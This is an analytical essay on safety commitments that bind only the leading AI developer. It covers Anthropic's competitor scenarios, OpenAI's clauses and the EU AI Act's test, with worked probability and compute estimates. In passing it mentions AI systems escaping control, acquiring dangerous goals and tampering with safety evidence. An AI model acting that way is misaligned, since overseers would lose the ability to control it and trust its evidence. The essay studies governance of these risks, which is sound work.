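# How to establish which AI developer is ahead when safety commitments bind only the leader

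## Safety commitments that bind only the leading developer

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Only some of the promises in these policies hold regardless of what competitors do. A leadership clause is a term in a policy, law or agreement that imposes a safety duty only on a developer that is ahead. The clearest one is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises that once its AI reaches a set level of capability, it will delay its work for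 as long as safety requires, provided that it has a significant lead.

Outsiders cannot readily see which developer leads, because developers train models, and often use them in their own research, months before selling them. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time, including in internal models (those trained but not released), so a comparison of products on the market may miss it. A lead is easiest to express as the number of months the next developer would need to match the leader's present capability. If company A has a model in March that company B could match only in September, A leads by six months, regardless of what either has released. Calculating the lead requires knowing what A has, what B has and how fast B is progressing, and even A can be sure only of its own model.

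### Why make a safety duty depend on rivals

In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on without any, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace at the frontier. The one that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable systems and to influence the rest of the industry. Its pause may therefore leave the world less safe. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party would accept a restraint that everyone shared, but a party that restrains itself alone bears the burden and gets little of the benefit. Anthropic concedes that this problem "has not yet arisen" in AI but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

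Anthropic's competition argument against a duty to pause depends on there being a rival that is close behind, less careful and unwilling to slow down. It fails without a close rival, because a developer with a year's lead can spend several months on safety and still be first. A leadership clause covers this case, and so keeps the part of the old duty to pause that holds even if one accepts everything Anthropic says about competition.

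In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is less categorical than the company's policy about how much a developer loses by falling behind. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract recruits and customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not. He also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a company in second place keeps a fair share of the influence, a developer loses less by pausing alone than the policy's introduction implies, and should need a smaller lead before it can do so. Amodei does not draw that conclusion. He regards a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful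 AI first, and argues for slowing down instead.

### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

The leadership clause is in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which sets out three scenarios and a commitment for each. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in its December 2 policy page update.

"Anthropic in the lead" has two conditions. Anthropic must have developed, or be about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. It must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe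 we have a significant lead".

The wording makes the duty harder to trigger than to end, and doubt counts against it in both cases. The duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a negative about every competitor, and it ends once the company stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant" or define "soon" or "imminently", and Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation.

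Those judgments matter because the argument the duty requires would be hard to make. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations at this level include security strong enough to stop even users or thieves backed by a top-tier state from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Employees with the most access, including the chief executive, should get no significant help from the models in causing one. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and should account for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic's plans for itself, regardless of what its rivals do, are more modest. It plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematically test how its models behave, and publish reports with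 outside review.

The scenario headed "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can assess that level, and delay its own work until it does. "General upleveling" is the mildest of the three. If a competitor adopts a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

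The collective-action argument applies in the gap between these scenarios. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards will have one within weeks, neither promise of delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. A reporting and approval procedure applies instead. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers from its models. It may judge that the risk from the whole industry is high and still go ahead, partly because it believes its own systems add relatively little. The report must then cover what Anthropic knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

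At the start of the appendix, Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine that a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also keeps the freedom to pause when no scenario applies, and says that it would strongly consider doing so. In November 2026 it did pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The freedom to pause is useful to a company that wants to be careful, but it doesn't give board members or critics a commitment they can hold the company to.

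### The automated-research threshold

The first two scenarios depend on the meaning of "highly capable", and therefore on the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will consider that threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

One is substitution, where the company's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic takes "competitive" to mean within a factor of five.

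The other is acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the normal rate, meaning twice the rate it would otherwise expect and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

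Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If computation and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer at double speed would increase its effective compute by a factor of about 81 in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

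Anthropic has revised the definition more than once. In February, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the bar at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified capabilities. The difference is large, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In July the company added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. The tools may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case there is little reason to expect runaway progress. Anthropic writes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

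The word "expect" in the definition matters for applying the leadership clause because it allows a company to cross the threshold on a forecast. Anthropic did so in November 2026, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The evaluator METR had already found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that models from mid-July had crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold.

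The threshold also has to apply to rivals, since the clause depends on whether any of them will soon have "such a model". Taken literally, this requires determining whether a competitor's models could replace its researchers at a tolerable cost, or whether automation is about to double its rate of progress. That information is in the competitor's internal records, and Anthropic has found it hard to settle the same questions about itself.

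### How the default changed

Anthropic's policy has always had a provision about competitors. What changed in 2026 was the direction in which it works.

The first two versions of Anthropic's policy started from a strict position. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Both versions also had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. Anthropic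 said it would then also press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 reversed this. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and moves up if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful too. The two designs might lead to much the same conduct if Anthropic had perfect information, but they lead to different conduct when information is poor. The old strict rule applied unless Anthropic had evidence about a rival that allowed it to relax, while the new one applies only if Anthropic has the required evidence about its rivals. Since Anthropic expects to lack that information in many cases, this reversal probably matters more in practice than any single phrase in the appendix.

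Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change. He led the work on the new version, and in 2023 he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies. He expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In his view, Anthropic had always said that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones, though he grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself unconditionally. He recalls that one original aim was to create pressure within companies, since staff will hurry to build protections if their company's own rules forbid it to train a model until those protections exist. The pressure worked up to a point. By his account, the current protections took great effort, and the highest level of security that people discuss for AI companies is not achievable at present. He also does not think sufficient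 regulation looks likely.

Another reason concerned honesty. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or a halt, so the company had a motive not to make that finding. Models were also becoming harder to evaluate. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating entry-level research, but admitted that such rulings required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The leadership clause does not remove the motive, because a finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to a halt. Under the clause, the company might also prefer not to find that it is the leader.

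Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but have partly changed their minds. They object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred governments and other companies to solve the collective-action problem, which a Risk Report with an alarming conclusion will not do. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also point out that a company that sets its own goals and judges its own progress is "grading its own homework". If, as Anthropic reasons, no company can act alone, they say it should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone.

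They defend the change by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last option, and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions, and that the new document's basic design principle is flexibility. Both assessments can be true, because people may have relied on a promise that was unlikely to survive. This history is a reason for anyone now judging the leadership clause to read its exact words closely and give little weight to the impression they create.

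### Two promises from OpenAI

OpenAI has tied its conduct to that of rivals in two different ways. The later one dates from April 2025 and resembles Anthropic's old escape clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported.

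In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time.

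The earlier promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Unlike a commitment that binds only the leader, this promise applies when OpenAI is behind and requires it to help the leader.

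Each promise turns on different facts about rivals, and each leaves something different in place when nobody can establish them.

| Promise | What it does | Facts about rivals that it needs | If the facts are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's escape clause (2024) | Lets Anthropic lower its safeguards | Another developer has passed, or will imminently pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The strict safeguards stay |
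| "Anthropic in the lead" (2026) | Obliges Anthropic to delay as needed | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No duty to delay |
| "Competitors have strong safety measures" (2026) | Obliges Anthropic to match them, and to delay until it does | Every competitor at or near that level can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause (2025) | Lets OpenAI change its requirements | Another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The requirements stay |
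| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Obliges OpenAI to stop competing and assist | A careful, value-aligned project is close to AGI, and closer than OpenAI | OpenAI goes on competing |

OpenAI's adjustment clause is the easiest of these to check. A release is a public event with a date, outsiders can test the product, and one rival's release can be enough to meet the condition. The Charter's trigger is a forecast, and people could argue for years about whether a project is two years from AGI. But it concerns a single project, which would have a reason to share evidence of its progress because it stands to gain OpenAI's help. Anthropic's leadership clause is harder to check than either, because it requires a conclusion about every competitor, including models they may not have released or even finished training, and none of them has promised to supply the evidence.

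## Turning the clause into a question that evidence can answer

Whether a developer is "in the lead" depends partly on facts about AI models and partly on what the phrase means. Before looking at any data, someone checking the claim has to decide what to compare, which rivals to count, which dates matter, how large a lead must be and how certain the answer must be. Any of these choices can change who leads, or whether anyone does, even if the models stay the same. Anthropic's policy is fairly specific about what to compare but leaves the rest mostly open.

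### What to compare, and with whom

Most rankings of AI models compare general capability, and even that can produce two leaders. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several standard tests into one score. They weight the tests using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which models differ most. In their four-test example, a point on GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions) counts about 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval (programming). They also offer a simpler version that weights the tests almost equally, and expect it to lose little accuracy.

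Suppose that company A scores 70% on GPQA-diamond and 90% on HumanEval, that company B scores 62% and 99%, and that they tie on the other two tests. B leads by a quarter of a percentage point on average if the tests are weighted equally, but A leads under the statistical weights. Equal weights may be good enough for separating strong models from weak ones, which was the study's purpose, but when two companies are close, the choice of weights can determine which one leads.

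A checker could instead compare one dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A company that concentrated on this capability could rank first in it but third overall. Anthropic's clause compares the ability to automate AI research, and different companies can reach its threshold by different routes, substitution and acceleration. A's models might be able to replace its researchers while A lacks the computing power to run many more experiments, so its progress hardly speeds up. B's models might still need human researchers but have doubled B's rate of progress. Since either route is enough under the policy, neither company would be alone in reaching the threshold.

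The clause uses the phrase "no other competitor" without defining "competitor". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic refers to "relevant" competitors and developers, also without a definition. If A is eight months ahead of every company that sells similar products, but two months ahead of a state laboratory abroad that sells nothing, its lead is two months if the laboratory counts as a competitor and eight if it doesn't. Anthropic's argument for the clause suggests that a developer should count if its arrival would make the delay pointless. That test would include foreign and state developers. It might exclude a rival with excellent safeguards, but the clause's wording does not, so a careful rival can release the leader from the duty to delay just as a reckless one can.

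Open-weight developers make it harder to decide which organizations to count. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can develop it further. If such a model is just short of the automated-research threshold, a checker could count either its publisher alone or every organization able to finish the work. Theft raises the same problem, since a state that has stolen A's weights has A's capability at once, however weak its own models are. Each organization added makes the duty less likely to apply, because the condition must hold for all of them.

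### Dates and distances

The clause's two undefined time words, "imminently" for Anthropic's own model and "soon" for its rivals', can also decide who leads. Suppose the nearest rival is five months away. Anthropic leads if "soon" means within three months, but nobody leads if it means within a year. The delay is meant to gain time for safety work, so "soon" could sensibly mean before the developer could finish that work. But harder safety problems take longer to solve, so more rivals would count as close, and the duty to delay would be least likely to apply when it was most needed.

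The date of the evidence matters too. If A finishes training a model in March and B finishes a better one in May, an assessment from April will put A ahead, and people may still be citing it in the autumn. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart and may describe the situation as it stood 30 days before publication, so the latest one could be about seven months out of date just before the next comes out. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analyzed, which helps to date its own progress but not its rivals'.

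The smallest lead that counts as "significant" determines how much delay the clause can require. If a developer pauses while its rivals advance as expected, its lead shrinks by a month every month. If it starts with a lead of L months and stops calling that lead significant at S months, it has to delay for at most L − S months. A six-month lead therefore allows up to five months for safety work if S is 1, but only one month if S is 5.

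For a developer that has only just crossed the threshold, "soon" and "significant lead" both refer to the number of months until the next developer crosses it. The two differ if the developer keeps improving its model, because a rival might then cross the threshold while still a year behind. That would prevent a new duty from starting, but a duty already in force could continue because the leader would still have a significant lead.

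### How sure to be

Anthropic's policy does not specify what probability counts as "clear evidence". The burden of proof, which determines the conclusion when the evidence is unclear, can affect the result more than everything a checker learns about the rivals.

Suppose there are four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of getting there soon. The chance that none does is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so there is a 59% chance that at least one does, even though each rival alone probably won't. If "clear evidence" means 90% confidence that no rival is close, the duty does not apply, because 41% is far too low. To reach 90%, the checker would have to put each rival's chance below about 2.6%, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.90. With ten rivals, the figure would be about 1%. Few people could defend such a low estimate for a company whose internal models they have never seen.

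If the burden is reversed, the duty applies unless we are again at least 90% confident that some rival is close. The evidence supports only 59% confidence, so the duty applies.

| Chance that each of four rivals gets there soon | Chance that none does | Duty needs clear evidence that no rival is close | Duty applies unless a rival is clearly close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | On | On |
| 15% | 52% | Off | On |
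| 20% | 41% | Off | On |
| 40% | 13% | Off | On |
| 50% | 6% | Off | Off |

The two rules disagree whenever each rival's chance is between about 2.6% and 44%, which covers most honest estimates about a secretive competitor. A compromise that applied the duty when a clear field was more likely than not would stop applying it once each rival's chance passed about 16%.

The burden of proof also determines how much a checker has to find out. Anthropic's rule requires evidence about every rival, but under the reversed rule, evidence about one close rival is enough to lift the duty.

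Developers have accepted a reversed burden of proof in other settings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated its models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same caution would make the leadership clause more likely to bind if Anthropic applied it to its own models, but less likely if Anthropic applied it to its rivals' models, because any rival it could not rule out would count as close. A checker should therefore ask whether a "cautious" assumption is about Anthropic's capability or a rival's.

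### If rivals advance together

Rivals' chances of success are linked because developers buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a new method can help several of them at once. Suppose an important method has a 25% chance of spreading through the industry, and each rival has a 65% chance of succeeding soon if it spreads and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each rival's overall chance is still 20%. But with four rivals, the chance that none succeeds is 61%, compared with 41% if their chances were independent, because successes tend to come together.

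Rivals can also hold one another back, for instance by competing for the same scarce chips. If four rivals each have a 20% chance of success, the chance of a clear field is 20% when one rival's success rules out the others', and 80% when they all succeed or fail together. Any other link between them gives a chance within that range, and Anthropic's rule stays off and the reversed rule stays on throughout it. However the rivals' chances are linked, a claim of 90% confidence in a clear field can't be justified if even one rival's chance is above 10%.

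The links do change the value of information. In the example with the shared method, learning that one rival will not get there soon raises the chance that none will from 61% to 77%. If the rivals were independent, it would rise only from 41% to 51%. With the shared method, learning that one rival will get there raises the chance for each of the others from 20% to 54%. A checker who can examine only one rival closely should therefore revise the estimates for all of them.

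### The cost of each error

A checker can fail to apply the duty to a developer with a clear lead, or apply it to one with a close rival. In the first case, the developer goes ahead without a strong argument that its model is safe, although it had time to produce one. The public, including people who have never used the product, bears the extra risk, while the developer keeps the revenue and its position. In the second, the developer's shareholders and staff lose ground and its customers wait for better models. If Anthropic's collective-action argument is right, the public loses too.

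A developer that delays by mistake will usually find out when its rival releases a model, and can then resume work. If the duty is wrongly judged not to apply, the mistake may come to light only after an accident, or never. But delay sets a developer back further once it reaches the automated-research threshold. A developer that has doubled its pace loses two months of ordinary progress for every month it stops, and may not catch up again. Reversing the burden of proof would also penalize it for its rivals' secrecy.

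The required level of confidence implies a judgment about how bad each mistake would be. If p is the chance that no rival is close, applying the duty is the better bet when p times the harm of a mistaken failure to delay exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a mistaken delay. Requiring p to be at least 90% makes sense only if a mistaken delay is about nine times as bad as a mistaken failure to delay. With p at 41%, the duty should apply if a mistaken failure to delay is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a mistaken delay. Anthropic has not published a ratio. Someone who believes the model could cause a catastrophe, and that the nearest rival is reasonably careful, would find nine to one hard to justify.

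### The European Union's test

Some safety duties in the EU AI Act already depend on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. Providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" have extra obligations to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can also designate a model for this class if it considers the model equivalent.

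The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate this total before the main training run begins, which they can do because they plan their computing budgets in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, so notice may be due before training has finished or even started.

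The provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, with evidence such as test results or forecasts. It bears the burden of proof, so its obligations remain if the evidence is inconclusive, and they continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the obligations end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to have been misleading. The provider mainly needs evidence about its own model, which is far easier to get than evidence about everyone else's.

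Lawyers disagree about how far a comparison with the frontier determines whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but not sufficient, since a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission agrees that a highly capable model could exceptionally fall outside the class, but it does not accept safeguards as a reason because, in its view, such a model still poses risks that the provider must keep managing. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

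The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise, but the computing threshold has not changed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but as the frontier advances, it covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

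Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator pick a reference model on the borderline of high-impact capabilities and count any model with a higher combined test score as having them. To save effort, a model that scored below, say, 65% on the first test would need no others. The regulator would update the tests and the threshold every six months, and drop a test once the three best models came within one percentage point of its maximum. That last rule is necessary because Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval could no longer distinguish frontier models. Their report gives the views of outside experts and does not bind the Commission.

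Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations by demanding information and access to models, and by fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

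The European test is easier to apply than a leadership clause, largely because a model only has to match the best ones. A regulator need not decide which of three close developers is first, or by how many months. When a rival catches up, the Act binds both companies, whereas Anthropic's clause may bind neither. A computing threshold cannot show that a developer is alone at the frontier, but drafters of a leadership clause could adopt the Act's other devices, especially the presumption that keeps the duty in force while people dispute the evidence.

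### A clause that could be checked

The template below settles each of the five choices, using illustrative numbers. It defines both "soon" and "significant" as six months. It identifies rivals by the computation they have used, so that it covers foreign laboratories and anyone building on published or stolen weights. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drafter who thinks a mistaken delay is the worse error could lower the 90% threshold, which would release the developer from the commitment on weaker evidence that a rival is close.

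> Once the developer has a model that passes [a published test of automated AI research], it will stop training and using more capable models until [a named independent assessor] accepts a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty applies unless the assessor finds at least a 90% chance that one or more rivals will have a model that passes the same test within six months of the assessment date. A rival is any organization, in any country, that has used more than [a stated amount] of computation in the past year to train AI models, whether its own or other people's. The assessor will make its first finding within 30 days of the developer's model passing the test, and a new one every 60 days, using evidence no more than 30 days old. It will publish its estimate for each rival and explain how it combined them. The duty remains in force until the assessor finds that the combined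 chance is at least 90%, even if evidence about a rival is missing.

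## Estimating position from computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the first thing an outsider can estimate about an AI developer, because chips, buildings and electricity are hard to hide. A handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the largest of them reports its revenue every quarter. The chips go into huge buildings that need local permits. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November that the largest site it tracks could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Amazon built that site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824.

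Judging who has the best model from these figures takes several steps. An outsider can count chips to within a factor of about 1.5, but estimates of the computing power used in a single training run have a far larger error.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could theoretically perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second. One H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second.

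Estimating computing power starts with counting the chips sold. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI computing by the average price of a chip, so an error in the price causes an error in the count. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. An analyst who assumed $30,000 would have counted only 3.3 million. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with the 4 million and 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals, most of which extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

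Satellite images provide a separate check. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, then uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. Since the computers turn their electricity into heat, this shows roughly how much power they can use. Permits for diesel generators often give another figure. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The larger errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

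The type of chip adds more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted cooling units on four buildings in Inner Mongolia and estimated 286 megawatts of capacity. They judged that three of the buildings were running, based on water vapor above a cooling tower and the blurred outlines of turning fans. Assuming that Huawei's chips go into service four months after sale, they estimated the computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Differences between chips also mean that a ranking by power can mislead. Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, probably because the Amazon chips at New Carlisle do less computation per megawatt.

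Epoch's map of sites is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss.

### From chips to developers

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google owns very many, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it divides them among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. A checker therefore needs evidence of how many chips each developer uses.

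The evidence for OpenAI is fairly good because the company has disclosed its total power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled those Nvidia was selling. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

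Anthropic has not published its total computing capacity, so Epoch relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's total. OpenAI had a motive to estimate low, because it was telling investors at the time that Anthropic had underestimated demand (Quartz, 2026). Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower figure. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

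Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

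The order of two developers can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If Epoch has overestimated the computing power of every Nvidia chip by 20%, correcting the error lowers the estimates for all developers that use them and leaves the ranking unchanged. Epoch considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in compute at that date, although their intervals overlap. It cannot tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips.

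The figures are also a year old. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer that added no capacity for six months would end up with about half as much as a rival that started level and kept growing. Rented capacity can change hands even faster. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which says that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the time. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so a large amount of compute could pass from one competitor to another in a few months, which is shorter than the lead many people would consider significant.

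### From a developer's chips to one training run

A developer's total computing power limits the size of any single training run, but the run may use only a small part of it. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The size of a run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve, times the length of the run. If OpenAI had put a fifth of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents into one run for 90 days, at 30% of peak speed, the run would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Those three assumptions are illustrative, and an outsider has little evidence for any of them. If the share of chips could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the achieved speed from 20% to 40% of peak, and the length from 60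 to 180 days, the largest possible run is 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 times the smallest. Better satellite images would barely narrow this range, because almost all of it comes from decisions inside the company.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Even an exact figure for training computation would not show how efficiently each developer uses it. Effective compute multiplies the amount of computation by the efficiency of the methods, which puts developers on one scale. If developer A trains with twice as much computation as developer B, but B's methods are three times as efficient, B's effective compute is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times A's, so B is ahead despite using less computation.

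To express the gap in months, divide the logarithm of the ratio by the logarithm of a year's growth for the developer that is behind, and multiply by 12:

> lead in months = 12 × log(ratio) ÷ log(annual growth)

If B has 1.5 times A's effective compute, and A's grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, B leads by 12 × log 1.5 ÷ log 9, or about 2.2 months. If automation has already doubled A's pace, so that its effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the same gap is a lead of only 1.1 months.

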